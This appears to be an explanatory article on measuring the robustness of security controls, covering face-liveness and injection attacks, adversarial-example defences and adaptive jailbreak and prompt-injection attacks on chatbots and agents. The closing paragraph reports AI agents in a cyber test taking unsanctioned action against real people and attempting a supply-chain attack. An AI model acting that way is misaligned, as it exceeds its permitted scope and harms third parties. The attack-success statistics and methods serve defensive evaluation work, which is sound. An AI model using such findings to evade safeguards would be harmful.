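Some products instead look for signs that a virtual camera is supplying the picture or that somebody has tampered with the phone. The check runs on equipment that the attacker may control, and it works best against tools that the vendor already knows. It can also flag honest people, because many use a virtual camera to change their background in video calls. CEN's specification has a clause on balancing security with use by the general public.

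Another approach compares the video with readings from the phone's motion sensors. When the user moves the phone, the face in the picture should shift to match. *Seeing Your Face Is Not Enough* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a system based on this principle that needs only a front camera, an accelerometer and a gyroscope. A video prepared in advance will not match the attacker's later movements. But most laptops and webcams lack these sensors, and an attacker who can replace the camera's data may be able to replace the sensors' data too. Xu and colleagues' virtual faces from 2016 already responded correctly to camera movement.

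Deepfake detectors examine the image itself, so they work however it reached the system. Banks in Hong Kong are trying them in a test environment run by the city's financial regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reports that Ping An measured over 96% accuracy.

Like any pooled rate, that figure can be high even when the detector misses many fakes. If one in ten test items was a fake, a detector that made no mistakes on genuine users could miss 40% of the fakes and still reach 96%. If the detector were instead right 96% of the time on both fakes and genuine users, a bank with 100,000 applications, 100 of them fake, would catch 96 of the fakes and also flag 3,996 honest customers. Only about one in 43 flagged applications would be fake, and the staff who reviewed them might soon stop looking closely.

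Combining defences helps because an attacker has to get past all of them, but as with NIST's combined algorithms, the gain depends on the defences missing different attacks. If a virtual-camera check missed 20% of attacks and a deepfake detector missed 25%, the two together would miss 5% if their failures were independent. An attacker skilled enough to hide a virtual camera probably also has better deepfakes, so the real figure would be higher.

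### How long the tests took

The prosecutors' January 2021 notice is a reasonable starting point for measuring the delay, because after it anyone in the industry could have known that injection had worked against a real system.

| Date | Event | Months after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Li, Wang and colleagues test commercial services with deepfakes | 19 |
| November 2024 | CEN publishes its specification for testing | 46 |
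| April 2025 | First working draft of ISO/IEC 25456 | 51 |
| July 2025 | NIST finishes SP 800-63-4 | 54 |
| February 2026 | Sweden approves the revised CEN specification | 61 |
| About March 2028 | ISO/IEC 25456 due, if it takes the usual three years | 86 |

Academic researchers tested commercial services within two years. Buyers waited almost four years for a published method that a laboratory could follow, or longer counting from 2018, when the Chinese pair began operating. The French security agency had already covered injection attacks in its 2021 requirements for remote identity checks, so companies seeking approval in France had a reason to prepare earlier than the table suggests.

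The delay was still much shorter than for presentation attacks. The magazine c't fooled a face login with a laptop screen in 2002, and ISO/IEC published the first edition of its testing standard in 2017. The group writing the injection attack tests could build on that standard, and CEN's specification refers to it throughout. Hughes expected the international draft to be stable by January 2026, so laboratories could start building prototype tests from it two years before publication.

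## The same question for defences of AI models

A liveness detector is a machine learning model that must give the right answer while someone tries to make it give the wrong one. Image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents are in the same position, and researchers have proposed many defences for them. The first evidence that a defence works usually comes from its designers. Since 2017, other researchers have retested dozens of these defences with attacks tailored to each one, and most did far worse than in the original tests.

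### Adversarial examples

An image classifier may correctly label a photo as a cat, then label an almost identical copy as a dog because an attacker has slightly changed the pixels to mislead that classifier. A person would not notice the change. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural one but that the classifier labels differently.

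Testers need to define how close the altered picture must stay to the original. One common limit lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another caps the total distance between the two pictures, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The limit is part of the threat model, which states what testers assume the attacker knows, has and can do. Carlini and Wagner tested defences against an attacker who did not know that the defence existed, one who knew how it worked but not its exact parameters, and one who knew everything about it. An attack that takes the particular defence into account is called an adaptive attack.

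Some defences try to make the classifier label altered pictures correctly. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Other defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, much as a liveness check does alongside face matching.

### Image defences tested again

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. Six of the ten were much weaker than their designers believed even against an attacker who did not know about them.

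Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defence could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Attack software usually finds a harmful change by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to the software, but the adversarial examples still existed. Attacks that allowed for this cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The other two defences relied on adversarial training. One kept 15% accuracy. The other kept 47%, and the tests did not contradict its designers' claims.

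Researchers took the criticism seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that came with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences, almost all with adaptive tests, and got past every one. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

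The table gives three examples from the 2017 and 2020 papers.

| Defence | Measure | Earlier result | After an adaptive attack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on altered digits | Attacks detected | 98.5% | 0% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Detector that checks how noise affects the answer | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Network that keeps only its strongest internal signals | Pictures classified correctly under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

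The network whose accuracy fell to 0.16% had also gone through adversarial training, which on its own leaves a network far more accurate. The extra defence had therefore weakened the network, although its designers' tests had indicated the opposite.

These counts are not failure rates for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, though they chose them before knowing the results and reported every result. Athalye and colleagues covered every paper at the conference that met their criteria, so the six complete failures out of nine did not come from picking weak targets.

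### Chatbots and agents

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. If the model is an agent, which can use tools and act for the user, a successful injection is called agent hijacking.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

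In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST and now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new attack made for that model succeeded 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% does not come from tuning the attacks to the test.

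They also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would practically always have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have failed on almost every attempt.

Later tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares existing defences under both kinds of attack, counting only the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On another model, the gap was 11.5 points.

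Public contests bring in many attackers with different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 clearly did better, but 0.5% is not a safe rate against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

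By late 2026, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). But a new automated attacker in the same paper could still reliably hijack models that had looked robust. Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the extra protections that Google places around them, so the complete products may do better.

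The source of the strongest attacks has also changed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that expert humans still routinely outperformed software at attacking language models. Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded where human attacks had nearly stopped working, and every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the defence stays the same.

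### Defences that have held

Of these defences, adversarial training has held up longest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, classifies 75.28% of the pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The model that survived the 2018 re-evaluation got 47% under essentially the same limit.

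The protection lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The same classifier labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Bunzel found that papers on robust models almost never report this gap, which is like reporting APCER without BPCER.

Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had paid testers attack the newest version for about 1,736 hours. In 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that draws detailed answers to all eight test questions. The system flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial on ordinary traffic, so it did not get this result by refusing everything.

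This is one of the strongest results for any language-model defence, but one flaw in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that the newest version is better than the one before it. Testers found five flaws in 569,000 attempts on the earlier version, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would turn up one flaw or none about 48% of the time. This kind of test has also missed a serious weakness before. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the earlier version, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

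Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine set-ups for a chatbot with secrets in its instructions, one of which had no protection. In a test of 250 attacks on each, only the unprotected chatbot leaked everything. When the attacks continued, five defences that had leaked only partially failed after between 390 and 2,770 attacks. The two set-ups that held had an output filter, a fixed rule that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on them, although six runs of 5,000 would total 30,000.

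An attacker cannot persuade a filter of this kind to ignore its rule, which is an advantage. But the scoring program looked for the same text that the filter blocks, so both would have missed a secret that leaked in an altered form. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, warned that a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective. Most of the paper's authors also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

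*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that people and attack software can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

### Certified by proof

When a liveness vendor calls its product "certified", it usually means that a laboratory tested it with a set number of fakes. In research on adversarial examples, a certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay below that size.

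The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to apply it to any classifier. To label a picture, the method makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, most of the noisy copies still look like ones the classifier could have received anyway, so the winning answer's share of the votes cannot fall very far.

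Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.
- pA is a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy.
- pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other single answer.
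- Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the classifier says "cat" on at least 80% of the noisy copies, and no other answer has a probability above 10%. Then

R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) ≈ 0.53

R is a distance between pictures, found by squaring all the pixel changes, adding them up and taking the square root. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.53 can change one pixel by about 135 of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 4 steps each. The smoothed classifier will still label the picture "cat" after any change within that distance.

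More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the best smoothed classifier at radius 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 49% the answer was both correct and provably stable. For the best classifier at radius 3.0, those figures were 44% and 12%.

The guarantee covers only changes of size R or smaller. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from the vote shares alone, because some classifier with the same shares would fail just beyond R. The guarantee also does not cover every change that a person would consider harmless. Rotating a photo slightly, for example, leaves the cat recognisable but can change most of the pixels. Other researchers have proved guarantees for some geometric changes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing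 to models that read both pictures and text, but its guarantee covers only changes to the picture.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a smoothed liveness detector confidently classified a silicone mask as a real face, the formula would certify that mistake as stable. A photo of a mask differs from a photo of a real face by more than the small changes a certificate covers, so certificates for genuine photos would not extend to the masks, prints and screens that laboratories test.

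Smoothing certificates also rest on sampling, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network and it has to be estimated from the noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all got the same answer, the rule of three would put pA at no less than about 99.7% with 95% confidence. With σ at 0.5, that gives a radius of at most about 1.4. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing deterministic method, reports that the share of false certificates from smoothing is typically below 0.1%, and that each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model.

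### Where the comparison with fake faces holds

Testers of face checks and of AI defences can try only some of the possible attacks, and the designers know many of those attacks in advance. Cognitec's Live-Check stopped every still picture that the magazine c't tried in 2002. The testers then worked out that it checked for small head movements and played it a video, which was an adaptive attack in Carlini and Wagner's sense. NIST's 2023 liveness test instead ran a fixed set of pictures once, like most early tests of language-model defences.

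In both fields, defences trained on known attacks can fail against others. Nasr and colleagues got past defences that developers had trained on examples of earlier attacks, and face software trained on one dataset's fakes often failed on fakes from another.

In both fields, a failed attack counts as evidence for a defence only if the attack could have worked. The FIDO Alliance makes laboratories check the quality of their fakes, for instance by showing that the fakes get past a system with no liveness detection. Athalye and colleagues recommend a similar check for image classifiers. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty.

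*RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to resist prompt injection, applies this rule to its own results. The researchers ran an adaptive attack program, but it made no progress against most set-ups, including ones with other defences. They wrote that a failed attack is not evidence of robustness and claimed protection only against fixed attacks.

### Where it breaks down

Physical fakes cost money for each victim, and somebody has to present them, which at a border gate means risking arrest. Phones also limit the number of tries. But a program can send thousands of prompts to a chatbot for very little money, and anyone with a copy of a model can practise attacks on it in private for as long as they like.

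An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the error rate. The table shows the chance of at least one success if attempts are independent. A rate of 2% is the most favourable upper bound for a product that rejects all 150 of iBeta's attacks of one type. The FIDO Alliance's stricter limit is 7%.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 200 attempts |
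|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 12% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 98% |
| 7% | 30% | 84% | Almost 100% |

An attack success rate that is tolerable for a phone that locks after five tries would be too high for a chatbot that allows hundreds. The figures are rough, and they may understate the success of an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure. Injection attacks on face checks fall between these two cases, because the attacker can repeat them easily but must submit each one to a bank, which can limit attempts.

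Software attacks also spread more easily than masks because a single prompt may work against several models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

Another difference is whether a test has a clear right answer. Liveness detection has one, because a living person either is or isn't in front of the camera. Tests of image classifiers do too, because a slightly altered cat is still a cat. Rando and colleagues argue that language models lack this clarity because people can type anything, "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often have to ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some apparent successes are trivial, as when a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat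 it.

This makes it harder to say what a defence should reject. A liveness check can reject every mask without harming honest users, since they have no reason to wear one. But a chatbot that refused every chemistry question would fail honest users, and an agent that ignored every instruction in an email could not do much of its work.

Careful test design removes some of the ambiguity. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker the goal of making the agent take a particular action unrelated to the user's request. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took that action with almost exactly the right details, so they did not have to judge harm. The actions were mostly harmless, which helped to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its ability to recognise a dangerous request. But a score on such a test does not show how often the agent would carry out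 an instruction that could do real damage.

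## How to state and test a robustness claim for a deployed control

A security control is a measure that blocks attacks, such as the liveness check in a banking app or the safeguards on a chatbot. Vendors often describe a control's robustness with phrases like "passed Level 2" or "stops 99% of attacks", which leave out the software version, the settings, the fakes used and the number of attempts. These omissions are partly why two competent testers can get different results for the same product. If a claim includes these details, a buyer can judge whether it applies to them and another tester can repeat the test.

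### What the claim should contain

The table shows a full claim for an invented selfie check.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Version 4.2 on three named phones, liveness threshold fixed, three tries per applicant |
| Threat model | An outsider with good photos of the victim, a month to prepare, up to €300 per fake and no inside knowledge; injection attacks excluded |
| Attack types tried | Prints, screen replays, paper masks, resin masks, silicone masks |
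| Attempts | 150 per type, with fakes of 15 people |
| Worst type | Resin masks: 3 of 150 accepted (2.0%), upper bound 5.1% at 95% confidence |
| Genuine users rejected | 24 of 600 (4.0%) overall, 7% on the worst phone |
| Known weaknesses outside the threat model | One custom-made mask costing €4,000 got through |
| Date | Tests finished on 12 March 2026 |

The upper bound of 5.1% needs the most care because it assumes that all 150 attempts were independent and that resin masks are the worst type. With more attempts, the control might have done as badly against the other four types, and a bound that covers all five types at once is 6.5%. If all three successes came from the mask of one person, counting people instead of attempts gives one success in 15 and an upper bound of about 28%. The vendor should therefore state how many people the fakes imitated and how the successes were spread among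 them.

The claim should also include the rejection rate for genuine users, because a weak detector can accept few attacks if its threshold is strict enough to reject many genuine users too. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* reports that the 2023 revision of ISO/IEC's testing standard introduced a measure that combines accepted attacks with rejected genuine users. A buyer should still ask for both rates.

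The idea of listing known weaknesses comes from the Common Criteria scheme. Its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), requires evaluators to act as an attacker of a stated strength. If they find an attack that only a stronger attacker could carry out, the product still passes, but they report the attack as a residual vulnerability. They must also record the configurations they tested and describe each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it.

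A harder attack may exist even when the list of residual vulnerabilities is empty. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, explains that evaluators need to report only residual vulnerabilities in the next category up. They typically won't have looked for anything much harder.

### Grading attacks by the effort they need

A buyer cannot tell from the name of an attack type who could carry it out. Common Criteria grades an attack by the time, skill, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires, and calls the total its attack potential. Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011) applies the method to biometrics. Evaluators score finding an attack and using it separately, then add the two scores. The table gives the range of points for each factor and the scores of an invented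 attack.

| Factor | Range of points | Finding the attack | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Skill | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
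| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 21 | 8 |

The invented attack scores 29. If it is the easiest attack that works, the score determines the product's rating:

| Score of the easiest working attack | The product resists attackers of |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | No rating |
| 20–27 | Basic potential |
| 28–34 | Enhanced-Basic potential |
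| 35–42 | Moderate potential |
| Above 42 | High potential |

Most of the points usually come from finding the attack. The fingerprint guidance therefore warns that its example ratings apply only while an attack is unpublished. If somebody posted full instructions for the invented attack, the 21 points for finding it could disappear, and the remaining 8 would leave the product with no rating, even though neither the product nor the attack had changed. This is a strong reason to date every claim.

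The grades are less exact than the points suggest. *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, a set of slides hosted by NIST, asks what makes someone "proficient" or "expert" and what equipment counts as "standard". The answers can decide a rating. If an evaluator judged the finder of the invented attack to be proficient rather than expert, the score would fall by three points and the product would drop from Enhanced-Basic to Basic.

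ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) applies this kind of grading to liveness detection. Its third part, ISO/IEC 19989-3, covers functional tests, with minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. Evaluators then run penetration tests, varying the fakes and rating those that succeed. The evaluation gives both an error rate and a statement of how much effort a successful attack takes. The coming standard on injection attacks may also grade attacks. The European Association for Biometrics expects it to weight them by complexity, in levels, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

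### Expert hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, uses a simpler measure for chatbot safeguards. It times how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system, while an expert attacking the newer one needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. Both attacks then worked about equally well at drawing out answers on biological misuse.

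Common Criteria's points would not reflect most of this fortyfold difference, because both times fall within a day and score zero. The scale suits products that resist attack for weeks or months, and few AI safeguards have lasted that long against experts. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

A claim that gives a time in hours should also state the system, the kind of request, who attacked it and when. The seven hours apply to one team attacking one system with one kind of request. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other requests, and that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. It also expects that a novice would take far longer than the team did. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal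 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours that experts needed in 2025 may overstate the effort needed now.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the same thing in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. FAR.AI's researchers built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They estimated the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 across every domain, $24 for Grok 4.5 on cyber attacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

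The $58 is the cost of a successful search, but the $14,000 is only a lower bound because that search failed. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor rather than a certificate, and says that for some models an expert attacker could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Testers also define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI counts one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, whereas Anthropic's testers needed detailed answers to every one of their test questions. A reported cost or time is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate achieved.

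### From one attempt to many

An error rate describes a single attempt, but attackers can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 2% chance of success (p = 2%), an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in five tries and about a 45% chance in thirty. The hypothetical selfie check allows three tries, so an attacker with a resin mask would have about a 6% chance at the measured rate of 2%, and about a 15% chance if the true rate were at the upper bound of 5.1%.

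If a first result shows that an attack is likely to succeed after a given number of tries, *CEM:2022* lets evaluators use this kind of calculation instead of repeating the attack. But the formula requires independent attempts, and attempts with the same fake are seldom independent. The table compares three situations in which the attacker keeps using one fake and the average success rate on the first try is 2%.

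| Tries | Every try has a 2% chance | One fake in ten works 20% of the time, the rest never | One fake in fifty always works, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 2% |

The first column applies to an attacker who makes a new fake for every try, whichever situation is true. New silicone masks are expensive, but new prompts or edited videos cost almost nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the first column, because p rises from one try to the next. A tester can find out which situation applies by presenting each fake several times and reporting the results for each fake, not just the total.

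### Lockouts and second factors

A limit on attempts caps n. The FIDO Alliance added rate limits to its draft biometric requirements in August 2017, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set limits for US government services. A face login may allow ten failed attempts in a row if its liveness detection meets NIST's requirements. After that, each further attempt must wait at least 30 seconds, and after 100 failures the system must switch the face login off. For biometric systems without liveness detection, the limits are five and 50 failures.

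NIST also recommends that tests show an IAPAR below 7%. At exactly 7%, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 52% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always would. The 30-second delay adds only 45 minutes over the other 90 tries. NIST allows agencies to set lower limits on tries, and an agency whose product only just meets the 7% figure has good reason to do so.

Lockouts limit tries on each account, so they do much less against an attacker who does not care whose account it is. Someone who tries a 2% attack five times on each of 1,000 accounts would get into about 96 of them without exceeding a five-try limit. When people open accounts remotely, there may be no account to lock, as with the suspect in Spain who made 38 attempts under 30 names. AI companies can ban users who keep trying to jailbreak a chatbot, but they cannot limit tries on an open-weight model,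 which attackers can run on their own computers.

A second factor helps if the attacker does not already have it. NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that the user has registered. Someone with a perfect mask but without the registered device fails. A thief who has stolen the phone only has to pass the face check (or enter a PIN). If one in twenty people able to make a good fake also had the victim's phone, an 18% chance of success over ten tries would fall to about 0.9% on average. Thieves who choose their victims would get both the photo and the phone, so the real reduction would be smaller.

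### Hidden attacks and adaptive testers

A vendor who knows the test attacks can prepare for only those, so NIST hid its attack types. This puts most of the burden on the organiser, who has to make the fakes, keep them secret and replace them once developers work out what they are.

The main objection is that keeping attacks secret also makes it harder for buyers to scrutinise the test, as with NIST's unnamed Type 4. An organiser could reduce this problem by publishing each hidden attack's grade for time, skill, equipment and knowledge without explaining how to carry it out, or by naming the attacks once developers have had time to respond. FAR.AI published a taxonomy of jailbreaks but held back some of its attacks, so readers know roughly what it covered without having every attack.

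Adaptive testers study the control and change their attacks when one fails. They have often got past defences that had passed earlier tests, so their failure to break a control is better evidence of its robustness than the failure of a fixed list of attacks. *CEM:2022* allows evaluators to adapt by devising new tests from what they learn during an evaluation, provided they record those tests.

Adaptive testing takes expert time, and the result depends on who does the testing. A control may look strong only because a weak team failed to break it, and two teams' results are hard to compare. A report on adaptive testing should therefore state the hours spent, the testers' experience, what they knew about the control and how many queries they could make. It helps if the same team also gets past a control known to be weak.

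### Retests after updates

A full round of testing at iBeta takes four to eight weeks, so a vendor that updates its app every month could never have a current pass for the version on customers' phones. A shorter retest can at least catch large losses of security. If an update raised the success rate of one attack type from zero to 5%, 59 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. For a rise to 2%, the same chance would require 149 attempts.

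Retests with stored images are cheaper still, because the vendor can run every old attack against each new version overnight. They show whether an update has made an old attack work again, but not whether it has made a new one possible. If the vendor keeps training on the same stored attacks, its model will eventually become fitted to the test. The main objection to outside retests is their cost, which favours large vendors. A reasonable compromise is a short outside retest after each change to the model or threshold and a full one each year.

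According to Biometric Update, BixeLab presents its evaluations of the vendor Aware as an example of assurance that builds up over repeated tests. Results for successive versions are more informative than a single pass, as long as the vendor also publishes the failures.

### Public bounties

In a spoof bounty, a vendor offers to pay anyone who succeeds in attacking its product. FaceTec, a US company that sells liveness software, started one in October 2019, and its *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023) gives the results so far. FaceTec offers a bounty for each of three platforms (browser, Android and iOS), for a total of $600,000.

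| Level | Kind of attack | Attempts | Bounty per platform | Bounties paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photos, videos and 2D masks | Over 88,000 | $30,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 3D masks costing under $300 | Over 2,000 | $30,000 | 0 |
| 3 | Film-quality masks and wax figures | Over 1,000 | $40,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Tampering with the encrypted face data | About 5,000 | $60,000 | 0 |
| 5 | Virtual cameras and injected video | Over 14,000 | $40,000 | 0 |

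Two people claimed level 1 bounties in mid-2020, both with videos. FaceTec paid them and patched the software. Their claims are useful evidence because the company had already passed its laboratory tests without an error, yet the public still found a cheap attack that worked. The programme also covers injection attacks, which the laboratories' presentation attack tests leave out. Kevin Alan Tussy, FaceTec's chief executive, told FindBiometrics in 2020 that testing laboratories have an incentive to keep the bar low and that official standards take years to update.

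The number of attempts is much weaker evidence. In the same interview, Tussy put the software's accuracy at more than 99.997%, based on over 37,000 rejected attacks. But that pooled rate mostly measures how many people made poor attempts. By 2023, four-fifths of the attempts were at the cheapest level and fewer than 3% used 3D masks. Anyone who had one of the two winning videos before the patch would probably have succeeded far more often than two times in 37,000.

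Suppose a realistic mask costs $5,000 and its maker expects a 10% chance of winning a $40,000 bounty. The expected prize is $4,000, so the attempt loses money on average, while a video costs almost nothing to try. A working injection attack could also be worth more to a criminal than to a bounty hunter, because it can open many accounts. An unclaimed bounty therefore shows only that anyone who knew how to win it preferred to do something else.

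FaceTec also runs the programme itself, setting the rules, counting the attempts and deciding which claims succeed. Its table does not include how many people or masks took part or how often the same settings rejected genuine users. Tussy said the company adjusted its decision thresholds after paying the two bounties, so earlier laboratory results do not cover the new settings. An outside referee who held the prize money and published the number of attempts made with each fake would remove much of the doubt at little extra cost.

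At least one vendor besides FaceTec now has such a programme, with different restrictions, although FaceTec argued in 2023 that no competitor's software could support one. Trust Swiftly's *Bounty Challenge* takes applications until the end of 2026. Trust Swiftly records entrants' real biometrics, deletes them when the challenge ends, and reserves the right to change the rules. Skilled attackers who value their anonymity will probably stay away, although their failures would be the most informative.

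### Incident reports

All these tests use people who pretend to be attackers. Only incident reports cover real attackers, and they can reveal attacks that no tester thought of, as the Chinese tax case did for injection. Collecting reports costs little compared with a laboratory test, but investigating them takes more staff time, and an organisation that reports an incident may lose customers or face legal claims.

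A lack of fraud reports is hard to interpret. ID Tech's *FaceTec Clocks 2.6B Annual Liveness Checks* (2024) repeats FaceTec's statement that its software performs more than 2.6 billion checks a year with no reported fraud. In its 2023 report, FaceTec limited the statement to customers with a properly deployed, up-to-date version, which leaves out some of the installations most likely to fail. The number of checks adds little evidence of robustness, because nearly everyone who takes one is genuine. The strength of the evidence depends on the share of successful attacks that customers would notice and report. If they reported one in a hundred, then by the rule of three, having no reports would be consistent with up to about 300 successful attacks. If they reported one in a thousand, the limit would be about 3,000.

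Incident reports are more useful when they explain the cause. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why the model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install). Other testers can use these details to check their own set-ups, which a count of incidents would not let them do.

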